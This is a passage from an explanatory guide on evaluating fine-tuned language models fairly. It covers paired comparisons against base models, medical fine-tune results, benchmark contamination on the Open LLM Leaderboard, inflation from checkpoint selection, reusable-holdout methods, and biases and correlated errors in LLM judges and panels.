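A fair comparison also has to pair each fine-tuned model with its own base model. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found that three medical models and three general ones gave patients answers of about equal overall risk, between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. The medical models showed fewer of some specific risks, such as dosing problems, and some of them were more overconfident. But the paper compared the medical model OpenBioLLM with Microsoft's Phi-3.5, while Jeong and colleagues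 list Meta's Llama 3 as OpenBioLLM's base. Any difference within that pair could come from differences between Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 rather than from medical training.

A merged model, such as the July 2026 Ostrich, may have more than one base, and it should have to beat the best of them.

### Counting the questions on which two models differ

Once each model has a suitable prompt, a small team can do the statistics by hand. Suppose a fine-tune and its base answer the same 200 questions. On 170 of them, both are right or both are wrong, so those questions can't show which model is better. On the other 30, only the fine-tune is right 18 times and only the base is right 12 times. The fine-tune's gain is

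(18 − 12) / 200 = 3 percentage points

If the models were equally good, each of those 30 questions would be like a coin toss. Thirty tosses give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12, in either direction, about 36% of the time (the exact p-value), so the gain could easily be luck.

The margin of error gives the same warning. If *b* is the number of questions only the fine-tune gets right, *c* the number only the base gets right, and *n* the total, the 95% margin is roughly

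1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The margin of error here is 5.4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.4. It is worth saving every answer, because a team that kept only the total scores, say 60% and 63%, would have to treat them as separate samples, and the margin would be about 9.5 points.

With 30 disagreements, the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the split is at least 21 to 9, a gain of 6 points. A longer test can detect a smaller gain. If the team asked 1,000 questions and the proportions stayed the same, the split would be 90 to 60 and the p-value about 0.02. These calculations assume that the team didn't pick the checkpoint because it did well on these questions.

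A low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for a gain, but it doesn't show that the answer key is correct. Ostrich's gain over Gemma 3 is probably too large to be luck, though some of it may come from errors in the key, such as the ivermectin answers.

### Newer models on exams and hospital records

Jeong and colleagues tested models that are now old, and both medical training and general models have since improved. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 medical models, most of them newer, with their base models on eight published benchmarks. These benchmarks consist mostly of exam-style questions, and the team then built a harder test, MR-Bench, from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions.

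MR-Bench gives a model a patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and current medicines. In one task, the model fills in drugs that the researchers have hidden from the prescription list. In the other, it chooses the procedures the patient had. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be right. Some of the wrong drugs are there because they interact dangerously with the right one.

| Medical model | Base model | Published benchmarks, base → medical | Hospital records, base → medical |
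|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% → 51.6% | 37.1% → 26.9% |
| m1-7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% → 59.8% | 40.4% → 39.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% → 58.4% | 40.4% → 41.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 57.8% | 28.5% → 37.3% |
| MedS³-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 58.5% | 28.5% → 43.3% |

All five models in the table did better on the published benchmarks, but MedGemma-4B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, lost more than 10 points on hospital records. Ren and colleagues give no margins of error, but m1-7B's loss of 1.3 points is small enough to be luck with 1,000 cases. They also didn't tune a prompt for each model, so a better prompt might recover some of MedGemma's loss.

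All nine medical models that started from Llama improved on both kinds of test. Llama's lower starting score may be part of the reason. HuatuoGPT's makers used the same training strategy on two base models, and it added 8.8 points on hospital records to Llama 3.1 but only 0.6 to Qwen 2.5, which had started 12 points higher. Qwen3-8B, an untuned general model, scored 43.6% on the records, slightly above every medical model in the comparison. A team might therefore gain more by switching to a newer base than by fine-tuning an old one.

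The hospital answer key records what doctors did, which isn't always the best treatment, so a curator who distrusts ordinary prescribing could object to it. The gap between the two kinds of test is still a warning that a model can improve at exam questions without improving at the work those questions are meant to represent.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Medmarks* about six recent medical models, including MedGemma-4B. They found that medical training improved most results on 30 public benchmarks and harmed few. Because medically tuned models often ignored instructions about answer format, their grader accepted a correct answer given as the option's letter, its text or both. A stricter grader would have marked some of those answers wrong.

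Even among these newer models, the advantage depends on the test. On questions with checkable answers, Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model with 235 billion parameters, had a win rate of 59.8%, about the same as the 60.3% of a general Qwen3 model of that size. On open-ended questions graded by other language models, Baichuan-M3 led 56.8% to 51.6%.

### Trained on neurology, tested on cardiology

A gain can survive a fair comparison without coming from new knowledge. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted medical exam questions by specialty, trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each of six specialties, and tested every copy on all six.

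| Test questions | Base model | Copy trained on the same specialty | Best copy trained on another specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 64.0% | 69.3% | 69.9% (neurology) |
| Gastroenterology | 67.5% | 73.3% | 76.5% (cardiology) |
| Infectious diseases | 65.3% | 69.5% | 73.5% (cardiology) |
| Neurology | 66.8% | 76.9% | 76.2% (cardiology) |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 65.0% | 68.7% | 70.5% (cardiology) |
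| Paediatrics | 64.5% | 70.2% | 71.7% (neurology) |

Training on any of the six sets of questions raised average accuracy from the base model's 65.5% to between 69% and 73%, but the copy trained on the same specialty as the test came first only in neurology. If most of the gain came from facts about a specialty, training on cardiology should have helped most with cardiology. The specialties do differ in content, since about 63% of the specialist terms in a test also appeared in the training questions for the same specialty, compared with 33% for other specialties.

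The differences between copies are less reliable than the improvement over the base. Each specialty had only 74 to 102 test questions, so the neurology copy's lead in cardiology amounts to less than one question. By chance, the copy matching the tested specialty would beat the other five 17% of the time. Across all eight models that Yan and colleagues trained, it did so about 30% of the time, so specialist knowledge may have helped somewhat.

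Yan and colleagues conclude that the training mostly moved the model from general text toward medicine, helping it use what it already knew. They base this on finding that training on any one specialty made medical terms from all six specialties more probable, while training on social science questions made them less probable. But they don't report how the model trained on social science scored on the medical exams, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain required medical content and how much came from practice with multiple-choice questions.

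The training didn't help every model. The smaller Llama 2 model averaged 37.7% before training and between 31% and 34% after training on any single specialty.

Suppose a model gets better at questions about herbs after a curator trains it on question-and-answer pairs about herbs. The curator can train a second copy of the base model on the same number of pairs about an unrelated subject, written in the same format. If that copy improves just as much on the herb questions, the herb pairs probably added little knowledge.

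### Fine-tunes that hold up

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six base models on the same medical data, which makes it easier to see how much the base matters. The data included exam questions, questions about clinical guidelines and invented patient cases. A larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the answers. Before training, the researchers removed 4,197 items that overlapped with evaluation data.

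Fine-tuning raised medical exam scores by 5.3 and 3.3 points for two versions of Apertus, a fully open model, and by 4.9 points for OLMo-2-32B. Chance would not easily explain these gains. Gemma 3 27B gained 0.6 points and two EuroLLM models changed by 0.2 points or less, all within the margin of error. Gemma 3 was already strong, but the EuroLLM models scored below the best tuned Apertus even after tuning, so a weaker base model doesn't guarantee a gain.

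Fine-tuning can still improve a strong base model. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B on exam-type medical questions from 74.7% to 81.0%, and larger models generally gained more than smaller ones.

How closely the training data matches the test seems to matter more. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues left out one part of the training data at a time, exam performance clearly fell only when they removed the existing medical questions and answers. Most of those questions came from the same exam collections as the test, though none were test items. Med42-v1, one of the few clear successes among the older models, was also trained on questions and answers.

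All six models also improved on HealthBench, a test of open-ended health questions that a judge model grades against criteria written by doctors. The larger Apertus model rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, partly because its answers were longer. Adjusting for length reduced its gain from 9.9 points to 4.6. After that adjustment, four of the six models still showed a gain larger than chance would explain.

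The medical training lowered average scores on general tests for four of the six models, mainly because it made those models worse at following precise instructions, such as a required format or length. Their scores on the test of that skill fell by between 17.6 and 31.4 points. Medical exams alone would not have shown this decline, and they could also fail to show that a model had forgotten facts on other subjects.

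The clearest successes are on narrow tasks with an agreed answer. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) trained open-weight models to assign standard diagnosis codes to tumour descriptions in German. Accuracy rose substantially, mostly during the first pass through the training data, and the gap between small and large models narrowed. The models trained on exactly the task they would later perform, and the coding system defined the right answer.

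It is harder to prove that fine-tuning made a model more accurate about nutrition or history in general. The fine-tuned model needs to beat its base model on questions like those people will ask it, including some in formats and on subjects the training didn't cover.

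## What does a held-out test protect against, and what does it miss?

A fine-tuned model can beat its base model only because it was trained on the test questions. A held-out test guards against this by using questions that the curator kept out of the training data. A model that does well on such a test has learned something that applies to new questions.

A held-out test no longer protects if its questions get into the training data by another route, and it protects less each time the curator uses the results to choose a checkpoint. It also can't expose mistakes in the answer key. If a curator writes 1,000 questions and answers and sets 100 aside, the 100 will contain the same kinds of mistakes as the other 900.

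### How TruthfulQA got into the training data

In 2023 the best-known ranking of open-weight models was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged scores on six public tests, including TruthfulQA. Late that year, models with 7 billion parameters, many of them made by hobbyists, began to outrank models ten times their size.

Two popular training datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, were part of the explanation. Each contains prompts, several models' answers to every prompt, and GPT-4's ratings or rankings of those answers. Some of the prompts came from TruthfulQA. A model trained on these datasets learned which answers GPT-4 preferred for the test's own questions, and those answers probably matched the official answer key most of the time.

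In the discussion *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI warned that the contaminated data had been used to train Zephyr, a model from Hugging Face's own researchers, and a model his institute was building. A maintainer of the leaderboard asked for a list of affected models, then closed the discussion "for inactivity".

Users raised the problem again in the discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* and began to trace which earlier models the top models were built from. Somebody had trained LeoScorpius on Nectar. Others had merged LeoScorpius into Trinity, which had become part of Go-Bruins. The contamination spread quickly because people tended to merge the highest-ranked models.

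The scores didn't have to rise much. According to a user in *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, preference training had raised LeoScorpius's TruthfulQA score from 63.95 to 68.83. That adds only 0.8 points to an average of six tests, but the model was then first on the leaderboard.

Hugging Face's staff tested the models users had named, using a tool still in development, and found they were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA. They flagged these models and hid them from the default view. They didn't test the whole leaderboard because the tool needed word probabilities they hadn't saved, and rerunning every model would have taken too much computing power. The users' list also wrongly included SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model whose makers had used a copy of UltraFeedback with the TruthfulQA prompts removed.

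### What the flags missed

The most consequential omission was Marcoroni-7B-v3. One user was suspicious because preference training had raised its TruthfulQA score by five points, even though its parent model had already had a lot of such training. Marcoroni's makers replied that they had used three public datasets, including Nectar, and had removed possible duplicates. The maintainers declined to flag the model without more proof. The user later thought of an innocent explanation for the gain, that fine-tuning a merged model might make it rely less on the falsehoods its base model had learned.

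Marcoroni's makers eventually deleted it, and the maintainers marked its results as deleted instead of contaminated. By then, many other models had been derived from it. Maxime Labonne, whose merges and tutorials were widely used, wrote in the discussion *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* that he was embarrassed to have spread contaminated models and that his own models should be flagged. A maintainer replied that there was no good way to make people declare their training data or parent models.

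A hobbyist could inherit the problem without using either dataset. CultriX, a self-described amateur, fine-tuned MistralTrix-v1 for about an hour on different data. In a Hugging Face discussion about flagging the model, another user traced it back through five others to Nectar. One link is uncertain because the user's chain and the model card name different versions of a parent model. CultriX had "absolutely no idea" that the data might be contaminated.

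Contamination made the scores unreliable, but the models weren't necessarily bad. Several users liked Go-Bruins better than anything else they had tried for conversation or humour. One user estimated from a private test that its true average was about 66 instead of 75. Keeping the test private protected it from contamination but also prevented anyone else from checking the estimate.

Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard in June 2024, including TruthfulQA. Its reasons, given in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, included contamination and tests that had become too easy. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on the site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". It had ranked more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page.

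### Looking for test questions in training data

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes two main ways to look for contamination. Anyone who has the training text can search it for long strings that also occur in the test, such as 13 words in a row. Anyone who has only the model can ask it to complete test questions word for word, or check whether it assigns them suspiciously high probabilities. The report collected 566 findings from 23 contributors, including 432 cases of at least some contamination. It lists TruthfulQA among the tests with evidence of contamination in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

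Developers still remove such overlaps, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did before training their medical models. Others stop using a test once too many models have been trained on it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, partly because leading models could reproduce some of its solutions from memory.

A curator can easily search the chosen sources for test questions, because a few hundred books fit on one computer. But a search for identical strings misses reworded questions. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on paraphrased test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on the originals. The curator also can't search the base model's training data without having a copy, and usually doesn't have one. Contamination there does less harm to a comparison between a fine-tune and its base,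 since it raises both scores. Merging in a derivative with unknown ancestors is riskier, because it may add memorised answers that the base model lacks.

In a test of facts, contamination can be hard to tell from successful learning. If a book gives the iron content of spinach and the model learns it, the training has worked. But if the curator sees that the model missed the spinach question and adds a page about spinach to fix it, the model will do better on that question than on the hundreds of similar facts it was supposed to represent. Following Meta's advice to find failures and add examples aimed at them therefore requires two sets of questions, one for finding failures and another for measuring accuracy.

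### The best of ten checkpoints

A test can lose its independence even if none of its text enters the training data. Suppose a checkpoint would get 70% of all possible questions on a subject right, and the curator tests it on 200 of them. Its score depends partly on which 200 the curator happened to choose. The standard error, which is the typical size of that luck, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points

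Now suppose the curator has ten checkpoints, all equally good, with independent errors. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard errors above the middle. The best checkpoint will therefore score about 75%, five points more than it deserves. The inflation grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of questions:

| Questions on the test | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
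|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.8 points | 5.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 2.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 4,326 (the size of SimpleQA) | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

These figures are too high for most real projects, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, every checkpoint scores too well, and that doesn't help any of them come first. Luck can put one checkpoint ahead only on questions that some get right and others get wrong. If exactly one of any two equally good checkpoints is right on a share *d* of the *n* questions, the best of ten looks better than it is by about

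1.54 × √(*d* / 2*n*)

For two checkpoints that differ on 30 of 200 questions, as in the earlier paired comparison, that is 3.0 points instead of 5.0.

Picking the highest scorer is a sensible way to choose a checkpoint when some checkpoints really are more accurate than others. Suppose their true accuracies typically vary by two points around the average, with the same chance variation in scores as in the last example. The winner would then score about 4.3 points above the average checkpoint but really be about 2.2 points better. Reporting the winning score as the model's accuracy would therefore be a mistake, and testing the model on fresh questions would give a fairer figure.

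### When each result shapes the next round

The inflation can be much larger if the curator uses each result to decide what to do next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels better than chance.

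In one experiment, researchers looked for measurements that were correlated with the labels in the training set and kept those that showed the same correlation in the held-out set. They then combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. The predictor was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out examples but only about half the time on new ones. Each measurement had a tiny accidental correlation with the held-out labels, and the predictor added up 500 of these correlations.

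A curator who merges the checkpoints that scored best on a test may be doing something similar on a smaller scale. Switching to a different test when scores stall, as Temiz did with Ostrich, gives a model another chance to score well by luck.

Reuse often does less damage in practice than this experiment suggests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors repeatedly checked their models against one held-out set, and a second, unused set decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring for large public tests, but chance affects the results more when a curator has only 200 questions. Comparing the two sets also can't reveal a wrong answer key, because it would affect both.

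### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

If the problem is that the curator learns too much from the test, one remedy is to reveal less. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a method for this in 2015 called the Ladder. A program keeps the held-out questions and the best score so far, and the curator sets a margin in advance. Each round has three steps:

1. The program tests the new checkpoint without showing the curator its score.
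2. If the checkpoint beats the record by more than the margin, the program announces the new score, which becomes the record.
3. Otherwise, the program repeats the old record, and the curator learns only that the checkpoint wasn't clearly better.

Small lucky gains never reach the curator, so they can't guide the next round. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, gives the guarantee. After *k* checkpoints and *n* questions, the announced record differs from the true accuracy of the best checkpoint by at most about

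(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

multiplied by a constant. For ten checkpoints and 200 questions, this is 34 percentage points before the constant, which is no use to anyone. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many questions, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds the same cubic growth for a simplified Ladder. Hardt's improved version adds random noise to the scores, but for the same small test it still gives 25 points before the constant.

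Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, uses two sets of questions. The curator can examine the first set freely, but only a program can access the second. When the curator submits a checkpoint, the program compares its scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the score on the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they are far apart, the checkpoint has probably overfitted to the open questions, and the program returns the hidden-set score with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold for how far apart the scores can be, so that the curator can't work out the hidden-set scores by trial and error.

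In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score. But the formula in the proof requires about 4 million questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, answers within five points of the truth for ten checkpoints, even with a budget of only one warning. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and don't intend the proof's settings for direct use.

### A version for a small team

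Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler approach that does give a small team a usable guarantee. The program answers only yes or no to a question such as "Did this checkpoint score above 80%?" Before the first round there is one checkpoint the team could submit. Before the second there are two, depending on the first answer, and before the third there are four. Over ten rounds this makes 1,023 possible checkpoints, so a team can allow for the chance that any of them gets lucky. For 95% confidence, the necessary margin is

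√(ln(1,023 / 0.05) / 2*n*)

| Sealed questions | Margin if the team uses them once | Margin for ten yes-or-no rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7 points | 15.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 4,326 | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |

With 1,000 sealed questions, a yes to "above 80%" means the checkpoint's true accuracy is above 73%. The actual error will usually be smaller than this 7-point margin. The margin holds only if the sealed questions are a random sample of the kind of question the team cares about, and no one on the team learns anything from them except the yes-or-no answers.

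The easiest arrangement is to use one set of questions every round and a second set only once, after choosing the final checkpoint. A team could divide SimpleQA into four parts of about 1,080 questions, test on one every round, and save each of the other three for an important release. Someone who isn't training the model should keep the saved parts, since the trainers may be tempted to look at them after a disappointing score.

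### New questions, same answer key

Sally-v1, a fine-tuned model, did extremely well on held-out questions written to its makers' own standard. The company a1c.io trained it to give metabolic health advice based on a set of rules the company calls the Sally v2 protocol. The rules favour eating vegetables before carbohydrates, taking certain supplements and limiting eating hours. They reject oat milk, low-fat dairy and the view that weight depends mainly on calories. According to the *Sally v1.0* model card, the company started from Qwen3-14B and trained it on about 5,500 questions and answers, then on about 3,400 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

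The makers held out 85 more pairs, in which one answer followed the protocol and the other violated it:

| Model | Chose the protocol's answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, the base model | 29.4% (25 of 85) |
| After training on questions and answers | 77.6% (66 of 85) |
| Sally-v1, after training on pairs | 97.6% (83 of 85) |

The rise is far too large to be luck. If the 85 held-out pairs were new, it shows that the model learned the protocol well enough to apply it to questions it hadn't seen. But the few thousand training pairs are about the same handful of foods and may include near-copies of the held-out ones, and the company hasn't published the pairs.

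Sally's medical scores are much less impressive. The *Sally Metabolic-Health LLM Leaderboard* reports an average of 55.2 across four standard tests: 80.8% on general medical questions, 58.0% on licensing exam questions, 67.0% on questions about research abstracts and 15% on medical calculations. The low average doesn't show that fine-tuning did harm, because the calculation score lowers it and the makers say that Sally's long instructions lower its scores on the exam and research questions by 5 to 8 points.

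The model card doesn't give the composite score for the base model, Qwen3-14B, which would be the useful comparison. The card reports no loss on the general questions and puts the base model at 65–72% on the exam and research questions. If the base model also scored 15% on calculations, its composite would be about 56 to 60. Sally's general medical accuracy therefore probably stayed about the same or fell slightly, while its agreement with the protocol more than tripled.

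The base model, Qwen3-14B, chose the protocol's answer 29.4% of the time. According to the leaderboard page, any other model would choose it about 50% of the time, "because they've never seen v2". Random guessing would give a score as low as 29.4% only about once in 10,000 tries. Differences in length or tone between the answers may account for some of the result, but the model seems to have favoured the advice that the protocol rejects. Training reversed its choice on at least 58 of the 85 pairs, and whether that made it more accurate depends on whether the protocol is right.

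The protocol is probably right about some things. Small trials have found that eating vegetables and protein before carbohydrates lowers blood sugar after a meal, and the rule against advising people with type 1 diabetes to fast is sensible. The theory that insulin rather than calories drives weight gain is much more doubtful. In a 2021 trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, 20 adults ate about 690 fewer calories a day on a low-fat, high-carbohydrate diet than on a very low-carbohydrate one, although the low-fat diet raised their insulin more. The theory's defenders reply that two weeks on each diet is too short.

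None of this could affect Sally's score on the held-out pairs, because the makers applied the protocol to every pair before setting some aside. More held-out pairs would only give a more precise measure of Sally's agreement with the protocol.

Holding out whole subjects, such as every question about dairy, would be a stricter test of whether the model can extend the protocol to new cases, but it would still not test the protocol itself.

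### Different people for the training and test questions

A team can reduce this problem by having different people write the training and test prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *LIMA* when they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 examples. They split into Group A, which wrote 200 of the training prompts and another 50 for choosing among checkpoints, and Group B, which wrote 230 test prompts. Another 70 test prompts came from Reddit.

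Choosing the checkpoint with a separate set of 50 prompts kept that choice from inflating the test results. But the test was used more than once, since its prompts were also used to compare training sets for a smaller model.

The groups were only partly separated. Zhou and colleagues admit in a footnote that the groups had "significant contact" before they began writing, which left "certain shared priors" visible in the data. Of the 50 test prompts whose answers they examined, 43 had a training example in a somewhat related format. They added 13 prompts unlike anything in the training data to the other 7, making 20 unfamiliar prompts. The model answered 45% of these excellently, compared with 50% of the original sample. Similarity to the training data may therefore not have mattered much, although 20 prompts are too few to be sure.

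LIMA had another safeguard that Sally lacked. Its test prompts had no answer key, and paid crowd workers chose between LIMA's answers and those of other models. These workers agreed with one another 82% of the time and with the researchers 81%, so the researchers' taste was evidently not unusual. But the test measured preference, and people can agree about which answer they prefer without knowing whether it is true.

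To test factual accuracy in the same way, a curator would need someone else to write both the questions and the answers without seeing the training data or the model's output. A friend who relies on the same books isn't a good choice, because the questions would be new but many of the answers would come from the same pages the model trained on.

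## Can another model, or a panel of people, serve as the outside judge?

A curator who wants an independent opinion can have another language model or a panel of people grade the test. How much this helps depends first on whether the judge works from an answer key.

A judge with an answer key, like the judge models in the AHA test, only checks whether answers match the key, so any errors in the key remain however good the judge is. If the judge has no key, it has to decide what is true, and its own errors affect the marking instead of the curator's.

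### Marking without an answer key

The 2025 paper *No Free Labels* measured how well models can tell whether an answer is correct. People marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, including answers to a new set of questions on business and finance. Judge models then marked the same answers. The judge models' overall agreement with the people could look high, but they did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

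Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped a great deal. When given such answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human markers more than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given answers written by a model.

A curator's test is likely to contain many questions that a judge can't answer, because curators often choose obscure or disputed subjects. Judges have similar trouble with specialist subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board, and a judge model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

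### Judges that favour their relatives

Judge models also tend to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote each.

For each pair of models, the rates at which the two models chose their own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%, so they can't both have reflected quality. If GPT-4 chose its own summaries over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time because they were better, for example, GPT-3.5 should have chosen its own only 30% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned judges to recognise their own summaries, the judges that did so more reliably also preferred them more strongly.

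Few curators would use a fine-tune to judge itself, but they may use a close relative, such as Gemma 3 to judge a fine-tune of Gemma 3. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family, using four families of open-weight models. Qwen judges gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while judges from the other families gave the same answers 54.4%. Most of the support therefore reflected good answers, and the family preference was 7.6 points. Across the four families, this preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

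The order of the answers mattered even more. In 55.4% of cases, the judge chose a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Random indecision would produce at most 50%, so position must have decided many of these cases. A team should therefore show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a reversal as a tie.

Training data can create a similar bias between unrelated models. A curator may use a language model to turn books into questions and answers, and then use it as the judge. To study this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Preference Leakage*) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students.

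For each student, they compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from that teacher and a rival:

bias = (teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

If the teacher gave its student 62% of the wins and the rival gave it 38%, the average would be 50% and the bias 24%. That is close to what Li and colleagues found when GPT-4o and Gemini judged their Mistral students. Between GPT-4o and Llama there was almost no bias. They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

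| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Average bias |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges recognised their students' writing only about as often as chance would predict, so they weren't knowingly favouring their students. Telling a judge about the problem in its prompt didn't help, but correcting its verdicts with human-marked examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

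The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so a curator who tests short factual answers may see little of it. If one company's model wrote the training pairs, the curator can reduce the bias further by using another company's model as the judge, though the two models may still make some of the same mistakes.

### Different makers, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more on errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

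The problem may be worse in specialist subjects. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right option.

A shared mistake is hard to notice because the judge approves it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

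*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families in one set of tests, this rises to 9.8%. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, the average between families, and the rate to 8.2%. Replacing it with a model that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers the rate to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. So a judge's accuracy matters more here than whether it comes from a different family.

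They also propose a check that needs no answer key. For each claim, the team also asks the judge about its opposite, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two judges each accept both, they share an error. But a judge that consistently accepts the wrong claim and rejects the right one will pass, so passing doesn't prove that a judge is reliable.

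### How many votes a panel is worth

A team might hope that a panel of judges would outvote each one's mistakes. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of ρ, a common estimate of the number of independent votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

However many judges the team adds, this never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.6 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched the key 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality should have matched it about 99.99% of the time.

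Newer judges still tend to make errors on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. However, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a large panel of judges that checked product descriptions outperformed each of its members.

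| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote against the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% against 71.8% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% against 91.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues, choosing the better response | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% against about 93% |
| *SynthAVE*, product descriptions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | Majority better |

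A panel can still be worth using, since a team without trusted labels doesn't know which judge is best. But the team shouldn't count every vote as separate evidence. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but still on only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew such samples and found that in up to 28% of them, one side's lead was statistically significant only if they treated all the votes as independent. It is safer to reduce the panel's votes to one verdict per question before calculating a margin of error.

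### What 200 expert labels are worth

If a team can afford some expert marking, it can use the experts' marks to correct a judge model's estimate. Suppose the judge marks 5,000 of a model's answers and rates 85% of them as right. Experts mark a random sample of 200 answers of the same kind. On those 200, the judge rates 86% as right and the experts rate 78% as right. The judge's figure is eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 8 = 77%.

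This removes the judge's average bias, but the correction itself depends on only 200 answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much the judge can help. If ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the best possible correction multiplies the value of the expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

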